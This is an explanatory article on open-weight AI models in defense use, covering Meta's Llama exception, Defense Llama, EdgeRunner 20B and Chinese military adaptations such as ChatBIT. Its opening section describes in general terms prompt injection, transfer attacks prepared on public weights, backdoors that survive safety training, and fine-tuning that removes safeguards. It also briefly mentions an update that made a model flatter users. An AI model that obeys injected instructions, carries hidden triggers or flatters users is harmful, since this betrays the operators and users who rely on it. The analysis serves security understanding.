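# Open-weight AI models in government and defense when adversaries hold the same weights

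## What does an adversary hold when a model's weights are public?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed plan of its calculations, they determine how it responds to any input. Armed forces and government agencies like these models because they can run them on their own machines without sending secrets to an outside company, but their adversaries can download the same files. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reports that Meta opened its Llama models to US defense and national security work in November 2024, shortly after reports that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama for possible military use. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms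 to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cleared eight technology firms for its classified networks in May 2026, and that its technology chief described the group as a mix of open-source and proprietary suppliers.

How much an adversary gains from downloading the weights depends on what the deployer (the agency, military unit or contractor that runs the model) has changed or added, and on what the adversary wants to do with the files.

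### What weights are, and how far "open" goes

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that a companion program, the tokenizer, turns into numbers. From the tokens so far the model computes a long list of numbers, *h*, and from *h* a probability for every token that could come next. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, write the last step as

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W*h* + b)

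where W and b are themselves part of the weights, and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Anyone who downloads the weights can compute the exact probability that the model gives any answer to any question, inspect the intermediate numbers in its calculation, and work out which small change to the input would make a chosen answer more likely. Someone who sees only the model's replies has to find such changes by trial and error.

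*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires an open-weight release to include the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model. Developers can keep the training data and training code private, and usually do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not count Llama as open source, a label that normally implies a permissive license, because Meta attaches restrictive license terms and publishes the code for running the model but not for training it. The missing training materials matter a good deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce the training, but much less to an attacker, who can do most of what an attack requires with the weights and the code for running the model.

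A closed model stays on its provider's computers. Users send text through an app or a programming interface and get text back, but they cannot see whether the provider rewrites the input, runs several models, or filters the output. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model without handing over its weights. Whoever controls the interface can watch for abuse and cut off abusers. The US telecommunications agency NTIA has pointed out that running downloaded weights locally limits this kind of monitoring. That helps a ministry keep outsiders from reading its queries, but it also makes misuse harder to spot.

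### From a base model to a working system

The base model is the published model that a deployer starts from. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* compares its role to that of Linux, the open operating system, as a common foundation that vendors modify with classified or specialized information. Defense Llama, from the US contractor Scale AI, is a convenient example because the company has discussed it publicly.

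Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of federal delivery, told DefenseScoop that commercial models refused some questions about war planning even on secure networks where only approved officials could ask them. So the company fine-tuned Llama 3, training it further on its own data, which included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. It also built example answers from the intelligence community's style guides.

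Fine-tuning starts from the published weights and adjusts them step by step to make the desired answers in the private dataset more probable. Formally, it minimizes the sum of −log p(desired next token) over those examples. If θ is the base weights, the deployer ends up with a fine-tuned derivative, θ + Δ. The adversary has θ but not Δ. Many of the later disputes about private fine-tuning concern how much protection Δ gives.

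The model is then only one component. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes what application builders commonly put around it:

- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the software places ahead of whatever the user types;
- document retrieval, in which the software looks up relevant passages in a database and adds them to the input;
- tools, which let the model's output trigger a search, run a command or fill in a form. A system that loops through such steps to finish a task is an agent.

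A model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, with no separate channel to distinguish them. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider exploits this by hiding instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the operator. Many deployers add a guard model, a second model that screens inputs or outputs.

The Pentagon's cybersecurity guide for AI, DoD (2025), describes a surrounding infrastructure layer that hosts the model, supplies computing power and monitors security. In 2024 the department preferred to run a model on an isolated network of its own, according to Breaking Defense (2024), partly so that officials could feed it sensitive data without leaks.

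A typical defense system built this way divides as follows.

| Part | Usual status | What an outsider may still learn or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights, architecture, tokenizer | Public | Everything |
| Documentation and published test results | Public | Known weaknesses, refusal rules, languages covered |
| Guard model | Public if the deployer took a published one | Which inputs slip past it |
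| Fine-tuned weights | Private | The base they came from, and often the subject of the training data |
| System prompt | Private | Parts of it, if the outsider can question the system |
| Document database | Private | Some contents, where the system takes in outside material |
| Tools and permissions | Private | General functions, from sales material |
| Logs | Private | Little without a breach |
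| Network location and users | Private | Sometimes the product or platform name |

The private rows outnumber the public ones, but several of them are only partly private. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) names the base model, the kinds of training material and the platform that hosts the product, and lists command and control among its intended uses. Tadross declined to tell DefenseScoop which classified networks run Defense Llama or which units use it. Secrecy in such a system seems to cover the details of deployment and hardly anything about the underlying model.

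### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know about the target. For open-weight models, white-box access means having the exact weights of the model under attack. *Full AI Model Access*, an entry in MITRE's catalog of attack techniques, explains that this access lets an attacker prepare and test an attack offline, where it is hard to detect. Failed attempts don't appear in the defender's logs because the attacker runs them on a separate copy of the model.

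NIST defines "white-box" access more strictly, requiring knowledge of the training data as well. By that standard, almost nobody has white-box access to Llama, and an attacker with the weights but not the data counts as "gray-box". Tan and colleagues require only the model's architecture, its weights and what can be computed from them, which is closer to what an attacker needs to optimize an input.

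An attacker with black-box access can send inputs to the target model and see its outputs, but does not have its weights. Grey-box access is anything between this and full access. The most important grey-box case for open-weight systems is an attacker who has the base model but not the fine-tuned derivative. *Misrouter* (2026) examines this case for language models, and *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) examines it for image models. In both, the attacker prepares inputs on a model it can inspect, hoping that the attack will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the model it cannot inspect.

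The typical adversary of a defense deployment therefore generally has white-box access if the deployer runs the published model unchanged, and grey-box access if the deployer has fine-tuned it.

An adversary who has the exact weights of an unaltered Llama has white-box access to the model but not to the system around it. The adversary still does not know the system prompt, the documents or the filters, and each of these changes what text reaches the model or what the system outputs.

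The grey-box case also assumes that the adversary knows which base model to study. Often the vendor has announced it. An announcement can leave some doubt, since "Llama 3" names a family of models with both pretrained and instruction-tuned variants, but the list is short enough that an adversary with time can prepare against every model on it. If nobody has announced the base model, *Misrouter* cites earlier work suggesting that an attacker who can query a service may be able to infer it from the replies.

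The three grades blur the difference between knowing a model and being able to reach it. *Misrouter* assumes a public service that anyone can query, which fits a chatbot on a government website. Tan and colleagues assume a "no-box" attacker, who holds the base model but cannot send the target questions or see its answers. This is closer to the position of an adversary facing a system on an air-gapped network, one physically cut off from the internet and other outside networks. That adversary may know the base model as well as its developer does and still need an authorized user to feed the system a document, image or message containing the attack, without ever learning whether it worked.

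### Three different worries

Arguments about open weights and national security tend to run together three worries that call for different answers.

An adversary can build its own tools from the weights, whatever the deployer does. Chinese researchers could have adapted Llama even if the Pentagon had never used it. Safeguards in the published model are a weak obstacle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone running the model can trivially disable filters released alongside it, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to remove their safeguards. Scale AI, working on the deployer's side, did much the same in its work on refusals. The cost of running and adapting the largest models keeps some people out, but not a major military. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management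 Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that misuse at the frontier is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors.

An adversary may also study the weights to attack a system that someone else runs. Here the deployer's choice of base model does matter, and so does everyone else's, because many applications are built on a few base models. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one of these can make many systems fail at once. Tan and colleagues add that an attack prepared on a shared base model may threaten models that have not yet been derived from it. Choosing a closed model reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, since attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

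The remaining worry is that an adversary will tamper with a copy of the model that others download. This depends on getting the bad file to the deployer. MITRE's *Model*, another entry in the same catalog, points out that loading a downloaded model often means executing code saved with it, so ordinary malware can travel in the file. The weights themselves can also contain backdoors, which NIST describes as hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on cue. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. An adversary can also publish a poisoned model of its own. Casper and colleagues argue that open models are more exposed to tampering than closed ones because they often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions, and a single participant can insert something malicious.

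A measure that addresses one of these risks may do nothing about another. Checking that a file matches the developer's original release protects against tampering in transit, but does not stop an adversary from using or studying the weights. Fine-tuning the model in secret may hinder an attack on the deployed system, but a foreign army can still build a chatbot from the public weights.

### Publication cannot be undone

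A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterward. A hosting site can take the model down, which deters casual users, but copies remain on private disks and other people can post them again.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was downloaded more than three million times a month.

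The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that deployers adopt it. The adversary still has the old version and can privately study a weakness discovered after release for as long as any system runs on the affected weights or on a derivative that inherited the flaw.

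## What did Meta allow in November 2024, and how has defense use grown since?

Before November 2024, the US military could download Llama's weights as easily as anyone else, but Meta's license did not allow military use. Anyone who downloads Llama 3 accepts Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. Among other things, users promise not to use the model, or let others use it, for activities that risk death or injury. These include "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", weapons development, the operation of critical infrastructure, and anything covered by US arms export rules.

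On November 4, 2024, Meta made an exception for the US government, allowing its agencies and the private companies supporting them to use Llama for defense and national security. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the exception in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). He named 14 partners, including the defense manufacturers Lockheed Martin and Anduril, the data company Palantir, the consultancies Booz Allen and Deloitte, and the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

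He gave several specific examples. Oracle was building a tool on Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Lockheed Martin was using Llama to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting the models in secure clouds, and IBM was supplying them to agencies that run their own data centers.

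Lockheed Martin (2024) gave more detail the same day. Its engineers had built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's own premises, and more than 40,000 of its US employees were already using the tool. The figure covers only a contractor's staff, and it may include people who used the tool's other functions but not Llama.

### A company waiving its own rule

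As Llama's owner, Meta can permit uses beyond those its license allows, and it did so without changing the text. Clegg's post does not mention the ban, and in August 2026 the Llama 3 policy on Meta's site still contained it, with no exception for governments. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) described both the approval and the policy's prohibitions, and a commentary in Startup Daily argued that the decision appeared to violate Meta's own rules.

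The exception is better understood as a side arrangement than as a term of the license. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the policy forbids their intended use, and promises to consider requests case by case. A contractor missing from Clegg's list therefore cannot tell from the license alone whether Meta will permit its use.

The later *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps the Llama 3 policy's military ban and adds a rule against circumventing or removing the model's safety measures. Scale AI trained Defense Llama to refuse fewer questions. A contractor that wanted to do the same with Llama 4 would presumably need Meta to waive both rules.

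None of this involved a government finding that Llama was secure. Clegg argued for the exception on economic and geopolitical grounds. He expected one open standard for AI to spread around the world, as Linux and Android had, and wanted it to be American rather than Chinese. He left it to the countries using AI for national security to do so lawfully and ethically. Meta confirms in its FAQ that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a model someone else has downloaded, so it could hardly have supervised them.

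Meta's inability to see who runs its models also limited the original ban. The ban restrained companies like Lockheed Martin, which have lawyers and a reason to stay on good terms with Meta. Chinese researchers adapted an older Llama model without Meta's permission, which they did not need to run the files. The waiver changed only what American agencies and contractors could legally do.

### The three days between the two announcements

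Reuters had reported on the Chinese work on November 1, three days before Meta's announcement. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, thought the exception was unlikely to be a response to that report, because Meta could hardly have assembled so many partnerships in a couple of days.

DefenseScoop reported on November 4 that Scale AI had configured and fine-tuned Defense Llama over the previous year, and that some military users already had it. Meta had presumably agreed to this privately earlier, since Scale AI described the model as a collaboration with Meta and quoted Meta's chief strategy officer in support.

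Meyer did see a looser connection. Members of Congress were citing the Reuters story to argue for export controls on AI, and Meta had an interest in showing that open models served American security. This may explain the tone of Clegg's post and perhaps its timing, but it does not show that the Reuters story caused the decision.

### What the General Services Administration checked

In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US government, added Llama to its OneGov initiative. Under OneGov, the GSA makes one arrangement for the whole government so that each agency does not have to negotiate its own. Most suppliers' arrangements involve negotiating a price, but Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* explains that Llama's did not, because Llama was already free to download.

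GSA said its role was to verify that Llama met federal requirements and to give agencies consistent access to it. Unlike Meta's waiver, this verification was a check by a government body. The announcement does not list the requirements or describe any attempt to attack the model. It cites two White House budget office memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it, which suggests that the review was mostly about procurement and governance.

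An agency could save some paperwork by relying on the GSA's review, but it would still have to test its own Llama system against prompt injection and pay for the computers. Meta advertised the arrangement as letting agencies build and deploy applications "for free", but further down it said "at a lower cost", which is more accurate.

### From the US to its allies

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that by the end of 2024 Meta had extended the exception to national security users in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group. In 2025 Kaplan extended it to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to the institutions of NATO and the European Union. He said Meta might add more countries in consultation with the US government.

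Kaplan's list of partners had grown to 19 named companies, including the chipmaker AMD, Google Cloud and the military software company EdgeRunner AI. But the only American project he described in any detail was a pilot with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, meant to show how AI combined with augmented and virtual reality could speed up routine repairs. He named no system that any of the newly added allies were using.

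European contractors may also be restricted by Meta's standard terms, which limit the rights of EU-based companies to use Llama's multimodal models (those that take images as well as text) from Llama 3.2 onward. Kaplan did not explain in his announcement whether the permission for France, Germany and Italy overrides this limit. A defense ministry in one of those countries would want that settled before paying a local firm to build on Llama 4.

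### Defense Llama

Scale AI's system is the best documented of the military systems built on Llama, though most of the documentation comes from Scale AI. The company's Dan Tadross told DefenseScoop in November 2024 that users from combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run US operations, already had access to it on certain networks. The project grew partly out of the company's experiments with those commands and with the Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting.

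Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama next to another commercial model. When asked which munition to use on a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian building, Defense Llama gave a long answer that raised factors such as the distance to the civilian building and the time available. The other model apologized and declined. When asked about Iran's tactics against coalition forces, Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs and the other model refused again. The demonstration showed that Scale AI had succeeded in making the model answer, but it is harder to judge whether the answers were good.

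The Intercept (2024) asked munitions experts about a similar example on Scale AI's website. In the example, a hypothetical user asks which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building with little collateral damage, and the model suggests three, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found factual errors and noted that the US has no 500-pound penetrating bomb. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, doubted that any American targeting team would use such a tool to choose weapons.

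Scale AI replied that the example was hypothetical and did not represent what the deployed model produces, and it added the caption "for demo purposes only". That may be a fair defense of the model, but outsiders have very little evidence for judging it. The company's announcement contains no test results, and Scale AI did not tell The Intercept whether its military customers use Defense Llama as the advertisement showed.

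In February 2026, Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* still offered models built on Llama 3 for operations planning and target analysis. Three months later, Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had awarded the company a contract five times the size of one from September 2025. The work is to sift data and assist decision-making, which Scale AI could do with Llama or other models, so the contract is better evidence of demand for Scale AI than for Llama.

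### OpenAI's open models and EdgeRunner 20B

In August 2025, OpenAI released Llama's main American competitors in this market, the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. By November, WIRED was reporting strong interest from the US military and its contractors, according to *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. One contractor had already published a detailed account of its work with the models.

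*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents and websites. Language models handled most of the preparation. One model summarized each document, and a second wrote questions and answers from the document one piece at a time, using the summary for context. A third then approved, repaired or discarded each pair.

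The researchers compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on four military test sets. They ran both models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The results below show how EdgeRunner 20B performed relative to GPT-5.

| Test set | Questions | Source of the questions | Low effort | Medium | High |
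|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | AI-assisted, checked by Army officers | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medic | 446 | AI-assisted, checked by Army officers | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Written from scratch by a former Army expert | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | AI-assisted, checked by Army officers | Loss | Win | Win |

The company presents this as parity with GPT-5, but seven of the twelve comparisons are ties, which means only that the test could not distinguish the two models. On the cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B's error rate was about 39% higher than GPT-5's, but with only 142 questions, that gap could be due to chance. On the 5,000-question set, which gives a more precise comparison, EdgeRunner 20B made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, a small but statistically significant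 lead.

The way the company made the tests may also have helped its model. Three of the four sets came from a version of the process that produced the training data. The researchers used different instructions and removed overlapping questions, but they acknowledge that some bias may remain. The model had no wins on the one set written without AI, which may be a sign of that bias. The researchers also withhold the absolute scores and keep the questions secret for national security reasons, though US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. Outsiders can therefore see that the two models performed similarly, but not whether either performed well enough to trust.

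Even so, a model small enough to run on a laptop came close to a much larger one on the material its makers cared about. On six general benchmarks, its only statistically significant decline from its base model, gpt-oss-20b, was in grade-school mathematics at low reasoning effort. FitzGerald and colleagues measured the base model's speed at 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air and 262 on a high-end graphics card, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet.

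After more than 40 full training runs, the team got its best results with a very low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. In two otherwise identical runs, raising the learning rate tenfold roughly doubled the error rate on the general military questions. Because the best results came from small changes to the public weights, the secret derivative probably stays fairly close to a file that anyone can download.

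None of this shows that soldiers use EdgeRunner 20B. The reseller Carahsoft markets it to government customers as suitable for air-gapped devices, but that is evidence only that it is for sale. FitzGerald and colleagues were still preparing tests of how often the model refuses military requests. Such refusals had prompted Scale AI to build Defense Llama.

### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

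On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, NVIDIA and the NVIDIA-backed startup Reflection to deploy their AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle hours later. Breaking Defense reports that the approval covers Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called working with open-source suppliers "a new effort here at the department", presumably referring to NVIDIA and Reflection. But according to Scale AI, Defense Llama was running on classified networks 18 months earlier. The effort may have been new in that the department was now dealing directly with the developers of open models, whereas Llama had arrived inside a contractor's product.

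Meta was not on the list, but Llama could still be included because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all among Meta's original partners, could provide it with their own services. The agreements also did not yet put the models into use. A Pentagon spokesperson said that some companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details, and the department did not say when the models would be available.

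### Meta's newer models

By then Meta's own commitment to open weights had become uncertain. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganized AI division, without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, whose recent versions had met a lukewarm reception. But Mark Zuckerberg promised that the new family would include open models.

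The first of these came in August. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* describes a 30-billion-parameter model that was trained to imitate Muse Spark and runs on a good desktop computer. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard license that doesn't ban military use. The model's documentation prohibits illegal uses, including violations of trade law, and refers developers to a separate usage policy.

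Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, on October 15. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training and that the weights are available from the hosting site Hugging Face and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2 of Muse Spark and describes software for fine-tuning it, so a contractor could adapt it much as Scale AI adapted Llama 3.

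Meta still publishes weights, but not those of its newest models. It had already released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, but declined to say then whether it would open that version (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta introduced its most capable models three days before the open release and offers them only through its own services (Meta, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). The defense exceptions of 2024 and 2025 were for Llama. If the conditions for Muse Spark Open restrict military use, Meta will have to make another exception for defense users.

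### Which systems are in use

The public record mixes working systems with plans and sales material. Sorted by how far each had got, it looks like this.

| System | Base model | Stage on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Llama | Llama 3 | In use on classified networks in November 2024, according to Scale AI; still on sale in February 2026 |
| LMText Navigator | Includes Llama | In use inside Lockheed Martin in November 2024 |
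| Army repair project | Llama | Pilot in 2025 |
| Oracle's aircraft maintenance tool | Llama | In development in November 2024 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b | Tested by its developer and marketed to government |
| NVIDIA and Reflection models | The companies' own | Cleared for classified networks in May 2026; no availability date announced |

The evidence of military use is strongest for Defense Llama, but it comes only from the model's vendor. No named military unit confirms in these accounts that it relies on an open-weight model in operations. Units may well be doing so in secret, since the Pentagon has little reason to disclose which model it runs on a classified network.

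Replacing a working system's base model means repeating the fine-tuning and testing, so military products can lag well behind the latest release. Scale AI was still selling models built on Llama 3 almost two years after Meta published the first Llama 3 weights in April 2024.

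## What did Chinese military researchers build with Llama?

The best-known Chinese military model built on Llama is ChatBIT, a chatbot that answers questions on military subjects. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) described it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, published in a Chinese defense journal in June 2024, five months before Meta made its exception for the US government. Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, presumably the source of the model's name, and one at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

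The researchers wanted a tool for open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from published material such as news reports and websites. They judged that existing language models generated false information too often for this work. So they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online.

*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites their paper when explaining low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. LoRA keeps the base weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's large tables of weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, LoRA adjusts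 only 80,000. With so few numbers to adjust, a university laboratory can afford to adapt a model that only a large company could have trained.

### What ChatBIT's test scores measure

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot, on questions of military knowledge. ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. These scores measure how much wording a model's text shares with a reference answer, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Other researchers had designed them for judging translations and summaries.

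- BLEU looks at runs of one to four words in the model's answer and averages the shares that also appear in the reference, with a penalty for answers that are too short.
- ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that the model reproduced, and ROUGE-2 is the same for pairs of adjacent words.
- ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

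Suppose the reference answer is "The destroyer carries 96 launch cells." A model that answers "The destroyer carries 69 launch cells" reproduces five of the six words and three of the five word pairs, so it scores 83 on ROUGE-1 and 60 on ROUGE-2. A model that answers "It has 96 vertical launch tubes" scores 33 and 0. An intelligence analyst would much prefer the second answer, because its number is right.

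A gain of two or three points therefore means ChatBIT's wording was slightly closer to the reference answers. It may also have made fewer factual errors, which was the purpose of the project, but these scores don't measure that. Training on 100,000 military dialogues could raise the scores just by making the model match the usual vocabulary and length of such answers. The effect would be stronger if the test answers came from the same collection as the training data.

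Vicuna was also a weak model to compare against. American university researchers had released it in March 2023, more than a year before the ChatBIT paper, and had built it from the same 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Beating it suggests that specialized training helped a little, but not that ChatBIT was good by the standards of mid-2024. Cheung describes two of the paper's examples, which are limited evidence because there are only two and the developers picked them. ChatBIT correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese measure of combat effectiveness.

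Press coverage made the model sound much stronger. Reuters reporters Pomfret and Pang (2024) wrote in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that ChatBIT outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as "ChatGPT-4". Cheung's account shows that the 90% figure referred to Vicuna. Vicuna's developers had said it reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, using GPT-4 only as the judge, and they called their evaluation non-scientific. The figure doesn't measure how ChatBIT compares with GPT-4.

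### Which Llama it was

Pomfret and Pang identified ChatBIT's base model as Llama 2 13B. The Japan Times version of their story gave the same model name, and *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, later repeated it. Zhang and colleagues themselves wrote "LLaMA-13B", Meta's spelling for the first generation of the model.

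The other details fit the first generation too. Pomfret and Pang dated the model to February 2023, when Meta announced the original LLaMA, but Llama 2 did not come out until July. Cheung linked the model to Llama 2 but cited Meta's paper from February 2023 and gave the training data as one trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. The base model was almost certainly the first LLaMA, as The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* and Mobile World Live reported.

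Meta gave the first LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, and only for noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted the files on the internet forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its terms, which allowed most commercial uses but, like Llama 3's, not military ones.

Meta tried to choose who received the first LLaMA, but the model leaked within days. Zhang and colleagues may have applied to Meta for it, but by 2024 they could easily have found a copy elsewhere without accepting any terms. ChatBIT is therefore a poor example of the effects of a deliberate open release, though Meta's later releases removed even the small effort of finding a leaked copy.

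The correction also affects the comparison with the U.S. military. Scale AI built Defense Llama on Llama 3, so the two militaries' best-known Llama products have different base models. ChatBIT shows that researchers linked to the PLA could adapt one of Meta's models, but they would have needed the Llama 3 weights to study the model underneath Defense Llama.

### Radar jamming, simulated troops and police work

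ChatBIT was one of several projects. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state aircraft manufacturer, used Llama 2 to help train a program that jams enemy radar in simulated air combat. Cheung describes a two-level system in which Llama chose the general jamming settings and smaller programs adjusted the tactics from moment to moment as the enemy maneuvered. The smaller programs learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, a number the designers assign to each outcome. In one simulation, adding Llama raised the reward by about 25–31%.

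That percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on the scoring the designers chose. A rise in reward from 100 to 128 is a 28% gain, but if every run had received an extra 100 points, the same jamming would have raised the reward from 200 to 228, a gain of only 14%. The researchers also decided how the simulated radar behaved, and a real one might react differently. In *Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more careful about a similar project at Beihang University in Beijing. They used a language model to plan the opposing side's movements in a simulated contest between drones over radio signals. The model often did better than fixed flight paths, and they present it as a way to make tests inside the simulator harder.

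NORINCO, a state arms manufacturer under US sanctions, looked at using Llama 2 for "computer-generated forces", the simulated units that troops fight against in training. The researchers wanted these units to adapt to the terrain and the enemy's movements. Cheung describes a proposal for more realistic exercises and reports no measured improvement.

In the police studies, Chinese authors suggested that Llama could extract information from reports, summarize incidents and sort them by type, leaving officers more time for emergencies. They also hoped it would help predict where police should go first. Cheung's section heading describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for predictive policing, but in that section Cheung reports only that the techniques were under study, for instance in the city of Yueqing.

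*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found Llama models in patent applications that several PLA institutions filed in late 2024. The National University of Defense Technology proposed using two small Llama models in a system for processing satellite images. In December, ChatBIT's co-author Geng filed an application for a tool that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. The application listed Llama as one of several possible base models, alongside Chinese ones such as Qwen. Meta had called this kind of use unauthorized six weeks earlier.

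The papers and patents show that researchers working for the Chinese military and its suppliers had Llama's weights, could modify them and were interested in a wide range of uses, but not that any unit used a Llama-based system in its operations. Zhang and colleagues described strategic planning and command decisions as uses to explore in future, and Pomfret and Pang found no indication in the paper that ChatBIT had entered service.

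None of this work describes an attack on an American system running Llama. The researchers used Llama to build their own tools and were not searching it for weaknesses. A military preparing such an attack would probably keep it secret, so the lack of published evidence is only mildly reassuring.

Outsiders can also misread such papers. In January 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including one from the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the newspaper misunderstood a vague and badly written paper, and that the experiment with Baidu's model never took place.

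### Meta's reply and the limits of a license

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". In a further statement, Meta called the alleged role of one outdated American model irrelevant because China was already investing more than a trillion dollars in AI (Nover, *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*).

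Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, also doubted that 100,000 dialogue records could achieve much, calling them "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But she was comparing fine-tuning with the original training, which Meta had already done. EdgeRunner AI's dataset of 1.6 million records is a fairer comparison. ChatBIT's was a sixteenth of that size, which is small but not absurd for teaching a trained model a specialized subject.

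Meta did not explain in its statements how it could stop the PLA. To enforce its terms, it would first have to discover a violation, and ChatBIT became public only because its developers published a paper. Meta would then need a court willing to act against a Chinese military institute. Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers". The RSIS commentary suggests technical safeguards such as Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, which the PLA could leave out.

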